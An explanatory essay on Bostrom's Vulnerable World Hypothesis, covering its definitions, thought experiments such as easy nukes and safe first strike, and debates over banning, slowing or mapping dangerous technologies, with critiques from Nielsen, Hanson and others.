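# Controlling dangerous technologies when policing and global governance are weak

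## What weak policing, weak global governance and mixed motives mean

Some technologies could let a few people or governments do damage on the scale of a whole civilisation. Nuclear arsenals already give some states that power, and researchers who study catastrophic risk worry that advances in biology or artificial intelligence could give similar power to many more actors. How far anyone can control such a technology depends partly on the technology itself, and partly on what the police can prevent, what governments can agree on, and what people want.

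The standard form of this question comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom counts machines, scientific ideas, ways of organising people and ideologies as technologies. Nobody can put a ball back, because technologies cannot be un-invented. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. He admits that the metaphor has limits, and it gives no estimate of how many black balls the urn holds, if any.

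The words "by default" are important. They refer to what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which he defines by three features of the present world.

### The three conditions

One feature is a limited capacity for preventive policing, which is the work of stopping illegal acts before they happen. Bostrom counts a state's capacity as limited unless its real-time surveillance and interception are reliable enough to make it almost impossible for any individual or small group on its territory to commit a crime, especially one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.

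No state meets that standard even for murder. Police in the European Union recorded 3,953 intentional homicides in 2024, or nearly eleven a day (Eurostat, 2026). The total was 4,448 in 2014 and reached its lowest point, 3,645, in 2021. These countries have working courts and professional police, and almost everybody in them disapproves of murder. Nobody has counted the murders that an alert neighbour or the fear of prison prevented, and prevention may well succeed most of the time. But a society can tolerate the failures only because a killer with ordinary means seldom kills more than a few people.

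The corresponding weakness between states is a limited capacity for global governance. Global governance here means any reliable mechanism for solving coordination problems between states, including those that affect vital security interests. In a typical coordination problem, every state would gain if all of them held back from something, but each gains even more by carrying on while the others hold back. Climate change is roughly like this, because a country pays the whole cost of its own emission cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else.

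The UN climate summit of 2026, COP31 in Turkey, ended without a deal on 22 November, two days past its deadline. It was the first to do so since Copenhagen in 2009, according to The National's *Climate talks collapse without deal at Cop31 in Turkey* (2026). European countries and Pacific island states were among those that rejected the final text as too weak, and the summit could adopt nothing without consensus. This is an imperfect example, because the gains from cutting emissions fall unevenly, and a country that depends on selling oil may honestly believe that it would lose. The collapse also did not undo what governments had agreed at earlier summits, as the news report *COP31 climate talks break down as EU, others reject deal* (2026) points out. Governments have also held five main rounds of negotiations on a plastic pollution treaty since 2022, but they failed to agree on a text in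 Geneva in August 2025. The next formal talks are due in March 2027, according to Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026).

States sometimes succeed in solving global problems together. Bostrom cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. But he thinks governments lack a reliable mechanism for such cooperation, and that this gap matters most where national security is at stake.

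The remaining feature is diverse motives, meaning that the world's many actors, both people and states, have a wide and recognisably human range of aims. Many act largely out of self-interest, seeking money, power, status or convenience. A few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

Computer crime shows a milder version of the same spread of motives. Hackers have disabled city services to extort money, and Bostrom attributes other damaging attacks to political ideology and curiosity. He adds that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon, or threaten to. But he argues that for any act, however reckless or self-defeating, a large enough population will include somebody who would choose it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by any punishment, which is more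 than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The rate is a judgement, not based on a survey or count, but a rate a hundred times lower would still leave 80 people.

The self-interested majority matters too. Nobody has to hate humanity to drive a car, and warming comes from hundreds of millions of such choices.

### Anarchy at the top and at the bottom

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, finds the definition interesting because its first two parts describe a type of civilisation mostly by what it lacks (*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, 2023). The word "anarchy" fits that, since it literally means the absence of government. But it can also confuse readers, because scholars of international relations have long used it for something narrower.

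In international relations, anarchy means the lack of any common authority above states to make and enforce rules. Realists, who see world politics as a contest between self-interested states, infer that each state must look after its own survival, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* explains. The contrast with life inside a state goes back to Thomas Hobbes. Individuals escape the war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign, but states have no sovereign over them, so their rivalry continues. Lechner (2017), in *Anarchy in International Relations*, distinguishes three senses of the word: the lack of a common superior, a horizontal relation between nominally equal states, and chaos, which is the popular meaning but matters least to the discipline.

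Bostrom departs from this tradition by treating anarchy as a matter of degree, hence "semi-anarchic", and by finding it among individuals within states as well as among states. In Hobbes's account, the sovereign largely ends anarchy within the state's borders. Bostrom points out that murder and rape continue in states that try hard to prevent them, so even a highly functional government leaves some anarchy among individuals. Scholars of international relations also questioned such a sharp line between domestic and international politics. *The Assumption of Anarchy in International Relations Theory*, a critique of that assumption, opens with a complaint from 1832 that anarchy is "one of the most vague and ambiguous words in language".

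Anarchy comes in degrees, so a society can move partly out of the default condition. A government does this when it gets better at intercepting plots, and two rivals do it when they accept inspections of each other's weapons. How far they need to move depends on the danger. If ruining a civilisation would take hundreds of separate attacks, a police force that stopped most of them might be enough, but if it would take only one, practically every attempt would have to fail. Bostrom calls a change in the default condition "stabilisation" when it is large enough to keep an existing vulnerability from ending in catastrophe.

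### The hypothesis and its threshold

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach a set of capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom sorts the ways this could happen into four types, ranging from destruction that has become too easy to accidents that nobody foresaw.

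He defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, and more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The economic loss would also be unprecedented. The Great Depression reduced world output by perhaps 15 per cent at most, and it took only a few years to regain most of the loss.

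Bostrom names a stricter version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold of harm roughly at human extinction. He prefers the lower threshold because he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies such as mass surveillance or a world government. People who dislike both remedies might accept them to avoid a nuclear holocaust, even one that left survivors.

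The hypothesis does not specify a date. It also does not imply that civilisation is doomed, since a person who accepts it can expect humanity to survive, provided the world changes enough in time. The phrase "at some point" means that no number of quiet years could refute the hypothesis, because the dangerous capability might always lie further ahead. A sceptic can fairly object to this.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, and adds that it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. This claim is weak enough that someone who thought the hypothesis had a one in five chance of being true could accept it.

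Nielsen approves of the move because he thinks a question can be worth asking before anybody knows the answer. He proposes a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He expects a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses. Both can be true, since his concerns civilisation being extinguished and Bostrom's concerns its devastation. For example, both would hold in a world where technology made two billion deaths close to certain but total collapse very unlikely. Two people who argue about whether the world is "vulnerable" may therefore have different events in mind.

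### Able, willing and not stopped

Deliberate harm on this scale requires an actor who is able and willing to cause it and whom nobody stops. Bostrom calls those with the means "empowered actors", whatever their motives, and those who are willing the "apocalyptic residual". The danger from individuals comes from people who belong to both groups.

An example with made-up numbers shows how motive, access to the technology and policing combine. If the share of people who are willing is Bostrom's one in a million, there are 8,000 of them in a population of eight billion. If one person in 100,000 has the means, and willing people are as likely to have them as anyone else, the expected number who are both willing and able is 0.08, so most likely there is nobody. If the technology gets easier and one person in a hundred has the means, the expected number rises to 80. Even if the police stop nine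 out of ten of them, eight still get through on average.

The weakest assumption here is that means and motive are unrelated. The number of people with both could be smaller than this assumption implies, because long scientific training may filter out unstable people, or larger, because a determined group can recruit experts or learn the skills.

Controls can act on any of the three parts. Keeping dangerous information from spreading, or restricting materials and equipment, reduces ability. Vaccines and air filters also reduce it by limiting what an attacker can achieve. The threat of punishment acts on will. It has little effect on someone who expects to die in the attack, so Bostrom considers deterrence inadequate against the most destructive technologies even if the police caught every culprit. Surveillance and interception raise the chance that an attacker is stopped. Screening job applicants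 at certain laboratories acts on the overlap between ability and will, by keeping the means away from people who show signs of the motive.

The same scheme covers states. A nuclear power is able to attack, may be willing to simply because it fears a rival will strike first, and has no authority above it that can step in. With pollution, nearly everyone is able and willing to pollute, and governments have not agreed to stop it. Accidents fit the scheme badly because nobody intends them. The useful controls for accidents are caution and a better assessment of the risk before anyone goes ahead.

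Weak policing and weak global governance mean that people who try to cause harm can't be reliably stopped, and mixed motives mean that someone is probably willing to try. Safety then depends mostly on those people lacking the ability, which is the condition that new technology changes fastest. Nuclear weapons have been a reassuring case so far, because an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of fissile material, which is difficult and expensive to produce. As far as anyone knows, no group outside a government has ever had an atomic bomb.

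Past cases cannot settle how serious the worry is, because no technology has yet devastated civilisation in Bostrom's sense. That record fits his view that humanity has been lucky, but it fits equally well with there being no such technology to discover. Expert intuition is a poor substitute. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the wartime chief of staff of the US armed forces, who had taught physics and chemistry, declared as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. His mistake does not make any particular danger more likely. The remaining evidence is indirect. A thought experiment can make a danger conceivable without showing that physics or biology allows it, and a mathematical model gives only what follows from the numbers someone put in. Histories of past attackers mostly show what people wanted to do, and tests of laboratory skill mostly show what people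 are able to do. The records of treaties and police forces show how well people have been stopped, nearly always at far lower stakes. Combining all this into one verdict would let strong evidence on one question hide weak evidence on another. For example, ample proof that some people want to kill millions is no evidence that they could get the means.

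## Thought experiments: the scenarios analysts consider

Bostrom builds most of his scenarios by changing a fact about nature or technology and leaving people, police forces and governments as they are. If civilisation then collapses, the original fact was protecting it. His four types of vulnerability differ in who does the damage and why.

### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes both reactors and bombs possible. Bombs turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

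Szilard would want to keep this secret, so he would ask other physicists not to publish. Few would listen unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the secret. The real Szilard made a similar request before the war and had some success, though a few colleagues refused because they wanted their work in journals or thought openness was sacred. In the imagined history, even if every physicist agreed, that would only delay the secret's spread, because nuclear physics would keep advancing until a bright student could work out the method alone.

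Suppose that Szilard and Albert Einstein then persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government cannot defend the ban in public without revealing the reason for it. It also has to close university physics departments, and the physicists who lose their jobs try to guess what the danger is. Some of those who guess correctly tell friends, to show that they know the secret, and others publish it on principle. In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy, because the article's author believed that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from criticism.

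The chance of keeping a secret falls quickly as more people learn it. If each person who knows has an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing it (a made-up figure), a group of 100 has about a 37 per cent chance of keeping the secret (0.99^100), and a group of 500 has less than a 1 per cent chance. Bostrom and two colleagues describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", which affects people who all mean well. If any of them can act alone, and they disagree about whether acting is wise, the one most mistaken about the danger may decide for everybody.

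No government could confiscate all metal. It could ban glass and seize batteries and magnets, but probably only after the loss of a few cities had created the political will. By then some people would have hidden batteries, and bits of glass would lie around for decades. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people end up living without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the police may summarily execute anyone who has the banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb. Even then, the survivors would remember how to make one, or their descendants would rediscover it.

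Real efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can focus on fissile material because it is scarce. That option is missing in the scenario, and nothing else on the list can replace it.

In this scenario, hundreds of people who have never met could together destroy civilisation by each destroying one city. They might act out of hatred, revenge or delusion, as part of an extortion plot, or just to see what would happen, and the first attack would give others the idea. Building hundreds of bombs and carrying them to hundreds of cities would still be a formidable job for one person. Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning that a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The diagnosis depends on hundreds of such people existing, which a thought experiment cannot establish.

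### How easy and how destructive

Two variations show how the ease of an attack trades off against the harm it does. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team also needs a year, but produces a biological agent that can kill billions with a single release.

Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive moderately easy nukes, so the scenario may not count as a civilisational vulnerability. Even if each bomb killed 100,000 people, attackers would have to set off 12,000 of them to reach his threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths, whereas one successful bio-doom attack would be enough.

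Suppose that ten teams try each year and the police stop each one with a probability of 95 per cent. With moderately easy nukes, two or three bombs would go off in five years on average, which would be appalling, but civilisation would survive. With bio-doom, the police would have to stop all 50 teams, and the chance of that is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a police force that is good enough for moderately easy nukes is hopeless against bio-doom. Bostrom expects that bio-doom would destroy civilisation within a few years.

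Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would reduce the risk of devastation by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive a future technology would be, so devastation might require one attacker or several thousand. He treats each order of magnitude in that range as about equally likely. Halving the number of potential attackers lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans four orders of magnitude, the risk falls by about 7.5 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about orders of magnitude. Halving the number would help much more if there were good reason to think that devastation always took thousands of attackers.

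### Safe first strike

Destruction can also become more tempting without becoming easier. In the "safe first strike" scenario, only large, technologically advanced states can build nuclear weapons, as in the Cold War, but the weapons work slightly differently.

Many nuclear strategists think that secure second-strike forces made the real Cold War more stable. These weapons would survive a surprise attack and could still destroy the attacker. Both superpowers had them by the mid-1960s. Before then, American war plans put much more emphasis on hitting Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis. Missile submarines were especially suitable as second-strike weapons because strategists believed that no attacker could find and sink the whole fleet at once. Keeping bombers in the air around the clock was very expensive and made accidents more likely. Missiles in hardened silos could survive if there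 were enough of them, but such a large arsenal could also threaten the other side with a disarming attack.

Bostrom imagines a world in which three facts about nuclear war are different. Submarines are easy to track. Nuclear weapons are more fragile, so one explosion destroys others over a much wider area. Launches are very hard to detect, so the victim cannot fire back before the missiles land. A country that struck first would wipe out its enemy and suffer relatively little, though it would still face fallout, a worldwide depression, and perhaps a nuclear winter, which war planners at the time mostly ignored.

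Simple arithmetic shows why this is dangerous even if neither government wants a war. If the loss from suffering a first strike is 100 and the loss from carrying one out is 5, a government that puts the chance of an enemy attack at p expects to lose 100p by waiting, so striking first looks better whenever p is above 5 per cent. If the enemy has a secure second-strike force, the loss from striking first is also 100, and waiting is never worse. Staying below the 5 per cent threshold is harder than it looks, because each government knows that its rival is doing the same calculation, and signs of nervousness on one side give the other reason to be nervous.

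Part of the scenario may once have been true. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet claimed that for a time the United States knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. No war followed, perhaps because tracking submarines is not enough without the other two changes, or because Soviet leaders did not realise how exposed they were. Bostrom also cites Lieber and Press, who argued in 2017 that better sensors, data processing, drones and AI are making small nuclear arsenals less secure.

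Two further changes would make things worse. Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, suppose the weapons are easy to hide. Neither side could then trust the other to disarm, because inspections could not confirm it. Attacking could also become profitable. Some scholars think conquest is less profitable in modern economies than it used to be, and that this has helped keep the peace. A technology that made land or raw materials more valuable might therefore restore the motive to attack.

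Bostrom classes "safe first strike" as a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. The danger comes from incentives that would move an ordinary leader more than from rare, extreme motives. If only one leader in a million would ever launch a first strike, a handful of nuclear states would not be very alarming.

### Worse global warming

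In "worse global warming", no single actor can do much harm. Bostrom imagines that the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is, so emissions that would have caused about 3°C of warming cause 15 or 20°C. He also makes fossil fuels cheaper and more plentiful, and clean energy more expensive. The warming might stay hidden for decades and then arrive abruptly. He adds that the scenario may threaten civilisation only if geoengineering, deliberate intervention to cool the planet, is also impossible.

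This is a Type-2b vulnerability, in which a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.

Bostrom uses a simple model to show how small a temptation might be enough to destroy civilisation. Suppose that almost anyone can take an action that saves them a fraction X of their annual income, and that civilisation ends if half of humanity takes it. If X is zero, few people do. He thinks an X of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world, judging by how little most people give to global charity. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt half of them instead of 1 per cent, this would avert disaster only if X was between 1 and 2 per cent. He admits that the evidence from charity is weak, because people may sacrifice much more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

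The climate scenario is hard to reconcile with the history of life on Earth. Carbon dioxide stood at about 4,000 parts per million in the Cambrian period, against roughly 410 when Bostrom wrote. If the climate were as sensitive to carbon dioxide as the scenario supposes, the Cambrian level would probably have disrupted the evolution of complex life, including the humans who later burned coal. Bostrom raises this difficulty himself and suggests a version closer to reality, based on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and they barely occur in nature, so the planet's history provides little evidence of how the climate would respond to large amounts of them. If industry had needed far more CFCs, and their effect on the climate had been dramatic but delayed, the result could have been similar.

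A stranger Type-2b case is the "runaway mob", which kills everyone it meets who refuses to join. Joining is therefore the sensible choice for each person, so the mob keeps growing. Bostrom thinks some future invention could make criminal organisations grow in a similar way.

### Castle Bravo and surprising strangelets

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history. He worried that it might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who would later lead the Los Alamos laboratory, had the possibility checked, and the calculations indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first nuclear test, in July 1945, confirmed this. Even so, a 1946 report on the question recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory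 experimental basis.

Nine years later, American scientists made a serious mistake in a different calculation. They predicted that the Castle Bravo test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and they assumed that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion. Lithium-7 contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Nielsen (2026) writes in *Which Future?* that the excess alone was about 600 times the Hiroshima explosion, and that the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation and caused many deaths, though the exact number is disputed.

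Bostrom combines the two episodes in a scenario he calls "Castle Bravissimo", in which a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and this danger was as easy to overlook as the role of lithium-7. All life on land would then have ended by accident in 1945.

This looks like a pure accident, but he then adds a complication. Suppose that the scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of ignition and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted everybody to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler might not wait, and they might have decided that a 1 per cent risk to the whole world was better than a Nazi monopoly on the bomb. (According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, and this may have made Hitler less keen on the bomb.)

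Bostrom counts an accident of that kind as Type-2a, rather than bad luck, if the main actors would have stopped had they been able to coordinate. In the race with Germany they probably would have, so the cause of the disaster is the same lack of trust and enforcement that makes a first strike tempting. The only difference is that each side imposes a risk of harm on the world instead of a certain harm. He sees a possible modern case in a race to build superintelligent AI, where a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to somebody more reckless.

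A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk that even well-coordinated people would run into, because they believe the technology's benefits outweigh its harms. Bostrom uses "surprising strangelets" as a cleaner example than the atomic bomb. In this scenario, a particle physics experiment starts a reaction that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and consumes the planet.

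Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible. Bostrom worries that the analysis might contain a mistake, as the Castle Bravo calculation did. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the true risk in those cases is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. The two error figures are invented, and nobody has a good way to measure them for a question that physicists have never got wrong.

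### What would have prevented each disaster

The most useful way to compare the scenarios is by remedy, so the table lists which missing capacity, preventive policing or global governance, would have been enough in each.

| Scenario | Type | Who acts | Why | Capacity that would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | 1 | Hundreds of unconnected individuals | Hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion, curiosity | Policing, if every state is willing to do it |
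| Moderately easy nukes | Probably below the threshold | A few small teams | The same | Policing would save cities; civilisation probably survives without it |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | 1 | One small team anywhere | A wish for mass death | Both |
| Safe first strike | 2a | A nuclear-armed state | Fear that the enemy will strike first | Governance |
| Castle Bravissimo during a race | 2a | A government building a new weapon | Fear that a rival will get it first | Governance |
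| Worse global warming | 2b | Billions of ordinary emitters | Money and convenience | Governance, with ordinary law enforcement |
| Runaway mob | 2b | Everyone who joins | Fear of the mob | Policing |
| Surprising strangelets | 0 | Well-meaning scientists | Expected benefits | Neither |

Preventing bio-doom would require both effective policing and effective global governance, because one careless country could ruin everybody. Bostrom compares a government that works well in other ways, but refuses to watch its citizens closely out of respect for their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

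In the warming scenario, ordinary enforcement is enough because emissions build up slowly. The authorities can fine polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape. It is harder to get enough governments to adopt the rules. In the safe first strike scenario, better policing at home might make things worse, since strong states are better at raising taxes and armies for war. A world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check. In the strangelet scenario, more caution might help, but only if the next group to get the technology were cautious too.

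"Policing" in the Type-1 rows means far more than any police force does now. In Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI software monitors continuously. If the software finds something suspicious, an officer looks at the feed and may send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom gave the tag its Orwellian name as a reminder of how a government could abuse the system.

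### From conceivable to likely

None of this shows that an easy route to mass destruction exists. Nielsen explores that question by considering "recipes for ruin", his term for simple, cheap and immensely destructive procedures that would be almost impossible to govern.

He finds that real nuclear weapons are closer to that description than he had expected. A one-kiloton explosion releases about 4 trillion joules, which would cost roughly $50,000 to buy as electricity. The B83, a large American hydrogen bomb, costs only about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to make for someone who already had the plutonium. The difficulty of getting plutonium, rather than the cost of energy, is therefore the single bottleneck that protects the world from something like easy nukes.

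Nielsen thinks the fact that a simple recipe for catastrophe has never arisen in nature is evidence only against recipes that chance would be likely to find. Matter can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random mixing have tried only a tiny fraction of them. People who understand the underlying science do not search at random, and dangerous weapons have generally come from such understanding.

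Nielsen's most striking example is a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in protective oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one and find the idea absurd. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and take its oxygen. Somebody who understood the chemistry could set the whole landscape alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry, so the planet may not work as described. It is still a better kind of example than easy nukes, because it needs an unusual place but no change to the laws of physics. It also shows that the danger of a technology depends on its surroundings. Similarly, whether a new virus can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity.

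The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving towards anything like this. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post named after Bostrom's paper, he observes that many people in the technology industry believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, but he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on an index of lethality. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

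This is a good objection to anyone who says the danger is visibly growing, but Bostrom does not claim that in his paper, as Hanson acknowledges. Easy nukes would arrive suddenly, after a single discovery. On Nielsen's magnesium planet, a chart of the damage one person could do would stay flat until the first fire. Cost per death is also a poor guide to the worst case, because someone who steals a weapon does not pay to develop it. These replies show that the hypothesis could be true without a visible trend, but they are not evidence that it is true. If a flat line fits both a safe world and a vulnerable one, it is not evidence for either.

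Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers warn against designing rules around extreme cases, and he thinks that unlikely catastrophes may be an equally poor guide to policy. For any extreme scenario that supports more government, somebody can invent one that supports less. Bostrom himself describes a world government that falls under a terrible ideology and never lets anyone try an alternative. He replies that the catastrophe scenarios give one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that he leaves the overall balance open. But he deliberately says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known already. Hanson objects that if thought experiments can uncover new benefits of strong government, people should use them just as actively to look for new dangers.

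The urn metaphor cannot establish how likely any of this is. Robert Harling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, tried to estimate the probability with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from its past record. If humanity has drawn n balls and none was black, the rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that at least one of the next m will be. (Harling's black balls cause extinction, which is worse than Bostrom's definition requires.) His estimate of the risk over the next century depended on what he counted as a draw and when he started counting. Counting one draw per year since the beginning of agriculture gave about 1 per cent, while starting 250 years ago gave 28 per cent. Counting each year of a person's life as a draw gave 62 per cent, and counting each billion dollars of economic output gave 90 per cent.

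All four calculations use the same past record, so their results differ only because of what each counts as a draw. Harling warns against taking the model too literally, but he does draw the modest conclusion that a clean record is not very reassuring if much more invention lies ahead than behind. Nuño Sempere replied in a comment on the post that the rule tends to give probabilities that are too high, because it treats any event as certain to happen eventually and so rules out the possibility that the urn contains no black balls.

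Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the urn model. He accepts it for philosophical thought experiments but finds it "quite suspicious" as a model of the real world, because inventors do not draw blindly. They build and test new technologies step by step out of existing ones, so he thinks researchers could map much of what lies ahead and identify the black balls before anybody draws them. Bostrom partly anticipates this objection by suggesting that the balls could have textures that hint at their colour, and that some could be tied together so that drawing one brings out others. Szilard had such a hint in *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells that predicted nuclear war and, as Ćirković points out, inspired him. But even someone who took Wells's prediction seriously would have had to find out how hard the bomb was to build, and the outcome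 in the easy nukes scenario depends entirely on that difficulty.

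## Arguments about banning, slowing or defending against dangerous technology

Bostrom rejects the most direct remedy for inventions that could ruin civilisation, which is to stop inventing. He defines technology so broadly that a complete stop would mean ending almost all inventive activity worldwide. He thinks this is unrealistic. It would also be so harmful that he would class success as an existential catastrophe, which he calls "permanent stagnation". A complete stop would also leave existing dangers in place. The nuclear-armed states would keep their weapons, while nobody could work on new vaccines or better ways of verifying disarmament.

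### Giving up particular inventions

Giving up only a few lines of research would sacrifice much less. Bostrom's main example is using lasers to enrich uranium. A uranium bomb needs a far higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, and raising that share takes a lot of energy and industrial equipment. Any method that needs less of either weakens an important barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. It might also make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but Bostrom does not think that could compensate. He would prefer enrichment to become harder and more expensive, though he doubts that anyone can make technology go backwards.

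He also thinks researchers should avoid bioweapons and any form of geoengineering that would let one person drastically change the Earth's climate. These are easy cases because the world would lose little of value without them. DNA synthesis machines are a harder case because biologists use synthetic DNA in ordinary research, so he only advises thinking twice before speeding up their development. He is more sceptical of amateur bioengineering, and asks whether glow-in-the-dark house plants are worth the risk of spreading the skills needed to make them. The debate over a moratorium on mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, also involves weighing benefits against dangers.

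Researchers often reply that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. Bostrom answers that a scientist's work must have some effect on when a discovery happens. If it has none, the work is a waste of time and money, and the scientist should stop anyway. His argument does not show that the effect is large. If ten laboratories are racing, one that drops out may delay the result by only a few weeks, and it loses any influence over how carefully the others proceed. Bostrom thinks even a month's delay could matter if the technology brings a serious risk every month until defences are ready.

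### Getting the order right

A government or research funder can also slow a dangerous technology without giving it up, and speed up whatever protects against it. Bostrom calls this differential technological development and has recommended it since 2002. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order matters, because a defence may arrive before the weapon or long after it.

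Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new weapon brings a 2 per cent risk of devastation every year until a defence against it is ready. If the defence comes five years after the weapon, the total risk is about 10 per cent. If it comes after two years, because the weapon's developers slowed down or the defence's developers worked faster, the risk is about 4 per cent. If the defence comes first, there may be hardly any risk. People end up with the same two inventions in every case, so the difference in risk comes only from their timing.

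If civilisation is gradually getting better at handling dangerous technologies, it is also safer for an invention to arrive later. Bostrom offers this improvement only as a condition, and someone who thinks international cooperation is getting worse could use the same reasoning to conclude that an earlier arrival would be safer.

The strategy fails if no adequate defence ever comes. In the example, a 2 per cent annual risk that never ends gives an 87 per cent chance of disaster over a century, and delaying the weapon by three years only makes that century start later. Bostrom accepts this limit. He thinks destruction might keep its advantage over defence even at "technological maturity", when people have nearly as much control over nature as they could ever achieve, and he suggests that nuclear weapons may be impossible to protect against with technology. Delay would still help in that case,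 because people would have more years before the disaster and more time to find other kinds of protection.

### Mapping technologies in advance

Differential development also requires somebody to know which technologies are dangerous before they exist. Ćirković, who objected that inventors do not draw from the urn blindly, thinks researchers can find this out. He proposes a map of possible technologies modelled on the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show which inventions players need before they can get others. Researchers would mark the dangerous branches, and governments could decide which to close off. He sees this as addressing the problem at its source, whereas surveillance and policing respond only once a technology poses a threat.

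Ćirković answers people who think mapping technology is hopeless by comparing it to finding the fault in a broken-down car. A car has tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic can find the fault with a simplified mental picture of what each group of parts does and which parts usually fail. Ćirković thinks a map of technology could be similarly rough. He points to "exploratory engineering", which tries to work out what future engineers could build within known physics, and to forecasting methods that combine expert surveys, patent records and simulations.

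The analogy leaves out that people designed the car and that mechanics have seen the same faults many times, whereas nobody has any experience of black balls. Ćirković answers doubts about complexity with a list of famous mistakes. Auguste Comte claimed that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris, and John von Neumann concluded in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. These examples show that experts wrongly call things impossible, even in their own fields, as Wright and von Neumann did. But they hurt his case as much as they help it, because a map of future technology would depend on forecasts by such experts.

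A useful map would also have to show how hard each invention is and how much damage it could do. That damage can be hard to predict. The Castle Bravo scientists misjudged the yield of a bomb they had already designed and built. But even a very incomplete map can be worth having. Critics of laser enrichment could see the danger by asking whether a new method would remove a known bottleneck, which is a much easier question than what other inventions are possible.

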